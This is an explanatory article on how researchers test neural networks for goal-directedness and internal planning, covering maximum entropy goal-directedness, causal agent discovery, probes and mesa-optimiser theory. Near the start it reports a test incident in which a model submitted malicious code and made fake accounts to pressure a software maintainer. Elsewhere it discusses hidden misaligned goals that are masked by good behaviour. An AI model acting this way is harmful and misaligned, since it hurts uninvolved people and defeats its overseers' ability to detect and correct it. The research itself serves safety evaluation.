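# Operational tests for goal-directedness and internal planning in neural networks

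## What a test for goals or planning has to detect

Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains a system's behaviour. Planning is choosing a present action using an internal representation of later actions or outcomes. Both ideas come from the study of people and animals, and in the past decade AI safety researchers have tried to turn them into tests for neural networks. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the many numbers, called weights, that a network's behaviour depends on, so nobody can find out whether a network has a goal by reading its code.

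The question has become practical because AI systems now work as agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry projects through many steps without a person approving each one. A common measure of their ability is the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) at which a system still succeeds about half the time. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts it at about sixteen hours for software tasks in May 2026, up from seconds in 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. But a time horizon measures success at assigned tasks, and it doesn't show whether the system is pursuing anything else.

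In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models acted against real people who had no part in the tests. In the worst case, the model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The log of those actions is not enough to tell whether the model was pushing too hard on its assigned task or pursuing something nobody had specified, and the two problems would need different fixes. Tests are also needed to show that a system has no goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that some prominent researchers want explicitly non-agentic systems, and the safety of those systems depends on their really having no goals.

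### Goals, world models and planning

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. In most of the work on this topic, the policy is a trained network. Many such networks come from reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, a reward function scores the results, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. A utility function also assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the system supposedly prefers. The reward function is part of the training set-up, whereas the utility function is a hypothesis about the trained system. Levine points out that an agent often does not adopt its training reward as its effective utility function, especially once it operates somewhere unlike its training environment.

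A test has to distinguish between pursuing a goal, having a world model, and planning, which people often confuse. A thermostat pursues a temperature in a thin sense, and anyone can predict its behavior on that basis. But it has no world model, meaning an internal representation that allows it to predict the effects of actions. Levine suggests connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat will then turn on the air conditioner and make the room even colder.

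A weather model contains a detailed simulation of the atmosphere but has no goal. A meteorologist can use it to work out what would follow from warming a patch of ocean, but it does not forecast rain in order to bring it about. A chess program might follow only rules about the current position, such as capturing undefended pieces, getting the king to safety and putting rooks on open files. An opponent does well to treat this program as trying to win, yet it never represents a position that is not already on the board. A satellite navigation device plans a route to whatever address the driver enters, but has no destination of its own. Goal-directedness, planning and world models are not completely separate, however. A planner needs some representation of what comes later, so it will usually have at least a simple world model, and a system that keeps reaching its goal under unfamiliar conditions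 probably needs one too.

The rules in the chess example are heuristics, meaning that each picks an action from features of the present situation without representing the future. Look-ahead means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one. A player who gives up her queen because she sees that this forces mate two moves later has looked ahead, even if she considered nothing else. Search also requires generating several sequences of moves, evaluating them and choosing among them. Evidence of look-ahead therefore doesn't establish search, and skill alone doesn't establish either. For example, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* points out that a simple learned algorithm that implements the rules for perfect play is enough for tic-tac-toe.

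### Two views of what a goal is

Most behavioural tests go back to an idea in the philosophy of mind. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance uses what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes the thing will work as designed, as when someone predicts that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what beliefs it ought to have given its situation, and what desires it ought to have, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. For example, someone taking this stance might say that a chess computer will not take your knight because it knows the capture would lead to the loss of a rook.

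Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, which treats a system as acting rationally on beliefs and desires. He raises the objection that this criterion lets in everything, even a lectern. If we suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power in this case, since everybody already knew what the lectern would do. For people, animals and chess computers, it gives predictions that we often couldn't make in practice any other way.

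The rival view is that goals and beliefs are internal states. On this view, having a belief is like having a virus, in that it is a fact about what is inside the person and behaviour is only a symptom. To see the appeal of this view, imagine a machine that plays chess using an enormous table listing a strong reply to every possible position. An opponent who assumed that the machine wants to win and sees what is coming could predict its moves about as well as a grandmaster's, but the machine would only be looking up entries.

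Dennett is less opposed to the internal view than his slogan suggests. He argues that if a thermostat had eyes, several ways of learning the temperature, and the job of choosing and buying its own fuel, its inner structure would have to be far more complicated, so rich enough behaviour severely constrains what can be producing it. He also insists that whether the stance succeeds is an objective fact, even though we are free to choose whether to adopt it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same tradition, that a goal-directedness score reveals only how well a modelling framework fits a system and not any underlying property of the system. That conclusion seems too strong if the score predicts what the system does next, which anyone can check, but it does count against reading the score as a description of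 the system's internal structure.

### Optimisers that training might produce

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a precise version of the internal view. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The definition does not depend on the system's outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does no searching. The person who designed it was the optimiser, since they searched through possible designs for one that would hold water. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger listed Dennett's stance among the competing definitions and called his own "very mechanistic".

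Hubinger and colleagues warn that training, which searches through possible weights, might produce a network that runs a search of its own. They call the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser, "mesa" being their opposite of "meta". The two may have different objectives. If programmers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door happens to be red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent navigates competently to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objectives of the base optimiser and the mesa-optimiser from the behavioural objective, which is the one an ideal observer would infer from behaviour alone. They can learn little from a behavioural objective on its own, because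 even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

In 2019 this was mostly conjecture. The paper's example, TreeQN, is a reinforcement learning agent that searches a tree of future states because its designers built the search in. Hubinger and colleagues argued that a sufficiently expressive network could learn something similar without being designed for it, which gave researchers something definite to look for inside ordinary trained networks. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they were assuming search is enough to produce a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If search is not necessary, a network made entirely of heuristics could still push the world steadily in one direction, and a test for search alone would miss it.

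### Three families of test

A behavioural test measures how well a candidate goal predicts a system's recorded behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues base theirs directly on Dennett's idea. The hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese predicts its behaviour well if it goes left when the cheese is on the left and right when the cheese is on the right, but not if it wanders at random.

A causal test determines what a system would do if its actions had different effects. The situation is described with a causal graph, a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow is a direct influence. In the mouse's case, its choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it eats. An intervention replaces the mechanism behind one variable with something the experimenter chooses and leaves the other mechanisms alone, which makes it possible to tell a cause from a correlate. For example,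 smoke is a sign of fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not start a fire. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would switch to another policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts this with a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe, which is well suited to stopping the water but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

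An internal test examines a network's computation through its activations, the numbers the network produces while processing an input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with each new sentence or chess position. They also have no labels showing what they represent.

A researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts one chosen piece of information. If she wants to know whether a chess network represents its opponent's next move, for example, she records the activations on many positions, pairs each record with the move the opponent played next, trains the probe on most of the pairs and checks its accuracy on the rest.

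High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may compute the answer itself. For example, the board position largely determines the opponent's reply, so a probe could work out the reply from activations that only encode the board. Using a simple probe and comparing its accuracy with that of the same probe on an untrained network reduce this risk. Even then, the probe may be detecting a by-product of other information the network represents. A network that tracks where every piece stands carries enough information for a probe to count the pieces, even if the network's choice of move doesn't depend on the count.

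To show that a network uses the information in its activations, a researcher has to change them and see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from another input. If activations from a position that calls for an attack on the left make a game-playing network attack there in a position that doesn't, they have some influence over its choice of move. Ablation is a cruder method that removes a component, or sets it to zero, to see what the network loses. Both methods can give unclear results. Zeroing a component can push the network into states that never arise in normal use, so that a drop in performance reflects general damage, and sometimes another component takes over the job and hides the loss. The logit lens, like a probe, reads activations without changing them. It applies the network's final output step directly to an intermediate layer's activations,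 which gives raw scores (logits) for the possible outputs. These scores show which word or move the network would favour if it stopped computing at that layer.

### False agents and missed ones

Any of these tests can mistake a rock for an agent or miss a real agent. Behavioural tests are prone to the first error because they consider only what a system actually does, and the rock in the pipe does exactly what an agent trying to stop the flow would do. Rajcic and Søgaard add the case of a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every strategy is equally good and random wandering can't be distinguished from pursuit of the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles this case by giving a score of zero for any goal the system cannot affect. The objection that one record of behaviour fits many goals is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its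 hunger, and a tester who doesn't think of the right goal will not score it.

False beliefs can also hide a goal. Levine imagines a pizza drone whose map mislabels a motorway as the delivery address. The drone leaves the pizza in traffic, so a test that scores it against the true address would suggest that it lacks the goal of delivering pizza. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this by combining behavioural tests with probes of the agent's internal beliefs. It judges the agent's behaviour against those beliefs as well as the truth.

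Causal tests rule out the rock, but they also rule out most policies from reinforcement learning. These policies stay frozen after training and would not adapt to a change in their effects, so Kenton and colleagues do not in general count them as agents. They do count a policy together with the training process that shaped it, just as they count a thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. But a test that generally excludes the frozen policy on its own would miss one that already does harm in a consistent direction.

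Internal tests usually give false alarms when they detect information that a network contains but doesn't use. They can miss a goal because different networks can implement the same goal in quite different ways. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This evidence is limited, because the networks solved artificial sorting problems and took no actions, and because most probes read activations, not weights. A neuroscience finding they cite may be more troubling. Mice that learned structured tasks encoded their progress through the task and did not need an explicit representation of the goal to reach it, so a probe trained to find the goal could find nothing in an animal that reliably reaches it.

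How serious each error is depends on how the test is used. Someone screening a deployed agent for hidden goals can follow up a false positive with a second kind of test. But for someone relying on a design being non-agentic, a false negative gives no reason to test further, because the result is the same whether the test missed a goal or there was none to find. A negative result therefore falls well short of certifying that the system has no goals.

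## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: scoring behaviour against a candidate goal

On Dennett's criterion, an observer should treat a system as pursuing a goal when that improves her predictions. To turn this into a number, she needs another prediction to compare it with. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set two kinds of explanation against each other. A device reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, while an agent acts so as to reach some goal. Both explanations assign a probability to the exact sequence of moves the observer saw. If she starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

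P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / ( P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device) )

where the vertical bar means "given". Each probability on the right is a weighted average, taken over all the goals the agent might have or all the rules the device might follow.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small walled grid with four coloured balloons. The possible devices were more than 10¹⁴ tables that map the previous move and the kind of square ahead to the next move. The possible agents were four balloon-seekers that sometimes make mistakes. The odds favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The odds still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was so hard to reach at all.

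The verdicts depended on which explanations were compared. The calculation classed one triangle that followed the walls as a device by a wide margin, but the four goals it considered for agents did not include avoiding walls, which an observer might assume was the triangle's goal. Another triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The calculation classed it as a device if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, and as an agent if they could occasionally switch. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe their result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge.

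MacDermott and colleagues kept the idea of comparing predictions but dropped the devices. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a candidate goal predicts a policy than uniform random guessing does. It can use any variables in a causal model, and it uses a different account of how an imperfect agent makes mistakes. Without the devices, MEG can't distinguish pursuing a goal from a reflex that produces the same behaviour. A mouse that follows the rule "turn towards the smell" gets the same score as a mouse that plans its route if they make the same moves.

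### Building the score

In MacDermott and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Cheese appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse moves left or right. The causal model's three variables are the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese.

The tester first picks a decision variable (the move) and a target variable that the goal might concern (getting the cheese). She then assigns the target a hypothetical utility function, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.

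Next, the tester works out what behaviour this utility function predicts. MEG uses a separate prediction for each level of competence, because if the only prediction were that the mouse always goes to the cheese, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis. For every expected utility that some policy could achieve, the tester takes the most random, or maximum entropy, policy that achieves exactly that much. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does at getting cheese. For example, a mouse could average 80% success by never missing on the left and succeeding 60% of the time on the right, but the most random policy with that average succeeds 80% of the time on both sides.

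Finally, the tester finds the policy in this set that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and subtracts the score of uniform guessing:

MEG(π) = max over q of E [ Σ ( log q(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the policy under test, q ranges over the set of most-random policies, d is the action taken, s is the information available when taking it, and n is the number of possible actions. The sum runs over all decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π. Logarithms are natural. A prediction scores 0 if it is certain and right, and less confident predictions score below 0.

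Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. With one decision, the most-random policies all have the form

q(d | s) = exp(β × expected utility of d) / (the same expression summed over all actions)

where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is uniform, and as β grows it concentrates on the best action. The best predictor of this mouse has β = log 2. The exponential is then 2 for moving towards the cheese and ½ for moving away, so the policy goes towards the cheese with probability 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Uniform guessing scores log ½ = −0.69. MEG is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. For a mouse that never errs, the best β is infinite, the prediction is perfect, and MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69.

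MEG counts only the part of the behaviour that the goal explains. A mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable, but its MEG for cheese is zero because it gets the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. The lopsided mouse that never misses on the left also scores 0.19, although someone who knew about its left-side skill could predict its behaviour better than that score implies.

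Doubling the utility to +2 and −2 doesn't change the score. The mouse's preferences stay the same, and the best β halves, so the predicting policy is the same too. A simpler method from inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, plugs the utility function into the exponential formula without adjusting β, so its score depends on the utility's scale. MacDermott and colleagues report that this score rises from −0.13 to −0.018 when the utility doubles. Those figures match the mouse that never errs. For the 0.8 mouse, the same calculation gives about −0.53 and −0.82, so doubling the utility makes that mouse look less goal-directed and makes the prediction worse than uniform guessing.

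### What the number means

MEG is never negative, because the uniform policy is always in the set of predictors. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, which a policy reaches when it is the only optimal policy for the utility function. The score can be read as evidence. Each run of the mouse that never errs makes the cheese hypothesis twice as probable relative to random movement, so ten runs give odds of 1,024 to one. The 0.8 mouse needs about 36 runs, on average, to provide as much evidence. Longer tasks can provide more evidence and so allow higher scores, which means that a system scoring 10 in one environment isn't necessarily twice as goal-directed as a system scoring 5 in another.

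If the system can't influence the target, MEG is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, and subtracting the uniform policy's score gives zero.

A policy that minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. The mouse that flees the cheese with probability 0.8 also gets 0.19, with β = −log 2. MacDermott and colleagues intend the score to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and reliably avoiding the cheese is no accident either. They add that anyone who prefers a signed score can make it negative whenever the policy does worse than random. The unsigned version has some appeal for safety testing, because testers would like to find a system that reliably works against what people want.

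### When nobody knows the goal

Often the tester suspects a goal but can't specify it exactly. For example, she may think a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. MEG then takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, which can include every function of the chosen targets. If the only outcomes are cheese and no cheese, and scale makes no difference, three functions remain: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and indifference.

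The targets have to include every variable the goal depends on. A robot that fetches whichever tool its user names scores zero if the fetched tool is the only target, because no fixed ranking of tools predicts what it will bring. Adding the user's request to the targets reveals its goal of bringing what people ask for.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through an earlier one, and the earlier outcome completely screens off the decisions from the distant one, then the system's MEG is at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the distant one. A system with a goal for next week will therefore also score as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state of the world, if the tester measures that state fully. This lets testers detect goal-directedness without waiting for a long plan to play out, but it makes MEG a poor guide to the system's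 ultimate goal.

### The CliffWorld experiments

For tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues compute MEG in Markov decision processes, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. Their algorithm starts with a trial value of β and works backwards from the last step. Each action's value is its immediate utility plus a softened maximum of the values at the next step, which includes a bonus for leaving several good options open. These values give the most random policy for that β. The algorithm then raises β if the real system gets more utility than this policy, and lowers it if the system gets less. Accuracy has a single peak as β varies, so this search finds the best β or, for a perfectly optimal policy, gets ever closer to the right score.

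When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network's weights together with β. This search may not find the best values, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score. Neither version requires the tester to draw a causal graph, but the tester must be able to run policies in the environment and can't rely only on a log of past behaviour.

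The test environment, CliffWorld, is a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind pushes the agent an extra square upwards 30% of the time. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In the first experiment, MEG fell as behaviour became more random, as it should. The policies acted optimally except on a fraction of steps, when they moved at random. With 10% random steps, MEG was 2.4 for the environment's own reward and 26.1 with an unknown utility function. With 50%, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both were below 0.1.

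The surprisingly large gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably comes from how MEG models mistakes. Its predicting policies make mistakes that lose a lot of utility much less often than ones that lose little. The policies in this experiment stepped off the cliff as readily as they took a harmless detour, so the best fit under the true reward is a low β, which also predicts their good moves badly. A learned utility function can fit better by penalising the cliff less. Orseau and colleagues' agents, whose mistakes don't depend on how much utility they lose, would have been a closer match. So a system that pursues a goal can score low for that goal if its mistakes differ from the pattern built into MEG.

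The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal region from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

When more policies do well on a reward, doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. This explains most of the drop in the middle column, although the score rises slightly at four squares. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does, so the best-scoring goal was narrower than the goal the policy was optimal for. The top row also shows that the unknown-utility score is only a lower bound, since the network should have been able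 to match the true reward's 37.8 but on average found only 34.3.

These experiments are small, and the paper warns that the method may be intractable in larger environments. The results show that the algorithm behaves sensibly when the right answer is known, but they don't show that it could find an unsuspected goal in a large network.

### Utility functions that fit anything

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches. If each twitch it makes has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, the creature is a perfect maximiser. If a measure allowed such functions, every deterministic system would get the top score.

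MacDermott and colleagues respond by leaving the system's actions out of the target variables. They accept that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. Testers should instead score it on the effects of that text.

This works as long as the targets don't record the actions in another form. In the three-square grid, the mouse that always goes left scores zero for cheese. If the tester adds the mouse's final position to the targets, a utility function that rewards being on the left gives the same mouse the full 0.69. Being on the left may be the mouse's goal, but by the same reasoning each of the twitching creature's postures could be its goal. In a rich environment, nearly every action leaves some trace, so excluding the actions themselves will not exclude much.

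The paper's footnoted alternative is to penalise complicated utility functions, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives reasons to doubt that simplicity is enough. It treats behaviour as the joint product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Even an observer who knows the policy completely can't recover both, because any reward function fits the policy when paired with some planner. One degenerate pair combines a reward for doing whatever the policy does with a planner that maximises immediate reward. Another reverses both, combining a penalty for doing whatever the policy does with a planner that minimises immediate reward. The degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations available, and the reverse of any sensible pair is about as simple as the original, so a preference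 for simple explanations doesn't rule out either kind.

MEG avoids much of this problem by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that the system is noisily rational, with a single number β for the amount of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption that observation alone cannot supply, and they point out that methods relying on it go wrong when a system makes systematic mistakes. The reversal also remains in MEG, which gives equal scores to seeking cheese with positive β and fleeing it with negative β. I think the assumption is reasonable for a measure of *how far* a system pursues a goal, but it means a low score can reflect a planner that doesn't fit the assumption rather than a missing goal.

 

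The choice of variables also matters in more ordinary cases. MEG misses a goal if the tester leaves out the goal's target, and recording the target as yes or no rather than in fine detail can change the result. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

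The score also depends on the situations the system visits. Two policies that differ only in their first move may then stay in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MEG also doesn't separate ability from motivation. It is 0.19 whether the 0.8 mouse wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell, or smells it perfectly but doesn't much want it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing a system's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

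### Four cases against behavioural measures

Rajcic and Søgaard test MEG with variations on the mouse example. They object that zero is the highest possible score in a grid with no cheese, so every mouse there counts as equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. The objection fails in this case because MEG measures the amount of evidence for goal-directedness, not a percentage of the maximum score, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence either way. Testing whether the mouse likes cheese requires a grid that contains some.

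Their second case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the zero-influence result applies, since one could draw a model in which the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility. But the score is zero even without that result, because when all policies have the same expected utility, the predicting set contains only the uniform policy. The score can rise above zero if the tester adds a target such as how long the mouse survives, but the mouse does influence that target.

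It is harder to tell whether the mouse wants this particular cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. MEG can separate the first two if the tester sets up a situation where they lead to different moves, for instance by swapping the block for a new one. With a single block in the grid, both goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Hunger is harder to separate from cheese because of the result about intermediate steps. If the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its MEG for hunger can never exceed its MEG for cheese, whatever the mouse wants. MEG also tended to be higher for narrow goals in CliffWorld. More experiments can rule out particular rivals, but there is always a finer description of the goal that nobody has tested, so MEG can only partly settle which goal the mouse has.

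In the last case, two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other and choose their moves at the same time. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop. MEG is defined only for graphs without loops, so it doesn't cover this case as it stands. Game theory has tools for this, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A tester could instead freeze the second mouse's policy, let the mice take turns and treat the second mouse as part of the environment. The resulting score would apply only to that opponent, and it would miss goal-directed bluffs, such as moving away from the cheese to mislead a rival that is learning from the first mouse's moves. This case is the closest to how AI agents are used, because they deal with people and other agents who respond to them.

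### Whether looking inside would help

Rajcic and Søgaard's second set of objections is to internal measures, and their main example is *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024). To avoid choosing a particular goal, Xu and Rivera use two procedures to generate policies. The first generates them at random, and the second draws random reward functions and solves for near-optimal policies. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under the second procedure to its probability under the first, and train a classifier to estimate this ratio. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, on the theory that earning them takes foresight.

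In artificial environments with ten states, the most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that kept moving and reached more states looked more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word), to imitate dense rewards, and others from one random token in each text, to imitate sparse rewards. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens in between. The training method therefore leaves a detectable trace, but it is much less clear that the trace is goal-directedness, since predicting one random token of a solution doesn't obviously take more foresight than predicting all of them.

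Internal tests face the difficulty that different networks can implement the same goal differently. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that part of a goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse could learn to find cheese by looking for something yellow. Where the yellow things are cheese, its behaviour is directed at cheese, but a probe would detect only yellow. This example seems to count in favour of internal tests as much as against them. If someone later put a yellow sponge in the grid, we could predict the mouse's next move from the probe result but not from the behavioural one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* argues for using both kinds of evidence, because a system with misaligned goals could behave well while that served its purposes.

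Rajcic and Søgaard, who conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, are right that a MEG score depends on the chosen variables, the class of utility functions, the environment and the assumed pattern of mistakes. A score reported without these choices would mean very little, but once a tester has stated them, the score is a definite quantity that another laboratory could check. Rajcic and Søgaard also allow that such measures can be useful when researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

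They propose placing agents in realistic simulations and watching for features such as persistence, without first trying to define or detect goals. This would handle interacting agents better than MEG does, although they concede that the simulations may go out of date as people keep changing how they use AI agents. An observer would still need to choose a candidate goal, because they can't tell whether an agent is persisting without some idea of what it is persisting in.

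## Discovering Agents: checking whether a policy changes when its effects change

MEG scores a system's behaviour in the environment where the tester observes it. To find out whether the system acts for the sake of an outcome or merely happens to produce it, the tester can change what its actions do. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to define an agent as a system that would switch to a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

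The definition excludes the rock in the pipe, because the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. It also works for very small systems, which Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices handles badly. If a system only ever chooses between two actions, its behaviour can be described so briefly that describing it in terms of a goal could not be shorter, but a tester can still check whether the system's choice changes when the effects of its actions change.

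### Variables and their mechanisms

A mechanised causal model adds a mechanism variable for each variable in an ordinary causal graph. The mechanism variable determines how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. The ordinary variables are whether he turns on the sprinkler and how green the grass is. The sprinkler's mechanism is his watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is how that type of grass responds to water. If someone lays a lawn that needs less water, Mr Jones will water it less, so the model has an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his policy.

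This arrow runs opposite to the ordinary one from sprinkler to grass, because the effects of watering shape the rule for when to water. Causal modellers usually assume that no such arrows exist. For example, the way air cools with altitude does not depend on how mountainous a country is. Kenton and colleagues keep that assumption for physical processes and drop it for agents.

Mr Jones can only adapt to a new lawn if he knows about it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) separates interventions that happen before agents choose their policies from those that happen afterwards, when it is too late to adapt. It models the first kind as changes to mechanism variables and the second as changes to ordinary variables. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this to several agents who each know about only some of the changes.

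Because an experimenter can't tell a mouse that the world has changed, she has to make the same change in every trial, give the mouse time to learn, and then measure its settled behaviour over many more trials. The mouse can't adapt to a change made in a single trial. So a system that fails to adapt may be indifferent to the change, or may never have learned of it.

### The mouse on ice

"Discovering Agents" (Kenton and colleagues) uses a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares, like the one in the MEG example, but this mouse doesn't see where the cheese is and the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese by reaching the right side (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or by slipping left when the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025),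 so it finds the cheese with probability 0.7. If it chooses left, that probability is 0.3.

The same calculation gives the best choice when the experimenter changes the ice or the placing of the cheese:

| Chance of going where it chose | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | right |
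| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | left |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% | right |

Suppose the experimenter starts from the first row and moves most of the cheese to the left, as in the second row. A mouse that has learned about the change switches to choosing left, which reveals an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. In the third row, she instead changes only the ice, so that the mouse usually slips. The mouse again switches from right to left, which reveals an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's policy.

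In the last row, the mouse succeeds much less often, but going right is still the better choice, so even a perfectly rational mouse won't change its policy. A tester who tried only this change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't respond to where the cheese is.

### From experiments to labels

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm tests every pair of variables, both ordinary and mechanism. It holds all the others fixed, varies the first of the pair and checks whether the second changes. If the second changes in at least one setting of the others, the algorithm draws an arrow from the first to the second.

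The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese. To detect this, the algorithm removes a variable's downstream effects, in a way the system can learn about, and checks whether the policy still responds. If the experimenter handed out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop responding to the ice. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to remove, and the mouse still responds to it.

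A further check removes the effects of the mouse's choice. If the ice carried the mouse left or right regardless of what it chose, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese usually is. A riverbed also changes shape when rainfall patterns change, but it would do so regardless of what the river then affected, so this check excludes it.

An arrow between mechanisms that passes both checks is a terminal edge. The second algorithm labels the variable where a terminal edge begins as a utility and the variable where it ends as a decision. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent, and all remaining variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds one terminal edge, so the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility and the mouse's position is a chance variable. Unlike MEG, this procedure doesn't need a candidate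 utility function, but the tester still has to include the relevant outcome among the variables. In a simple causal chain of three variables, no mechanism responds to any other, so the algorithm identifies no agents.

### When the labels are correct

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together give the correct labels under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions influence its own utilities, and these decisions and utilities form a group separate from every other agent's.
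- Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, including those that arise only because of the experiment.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch policy for no reason.
- Only decisions adapt for the sake of their downstream effects.
- The tester can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

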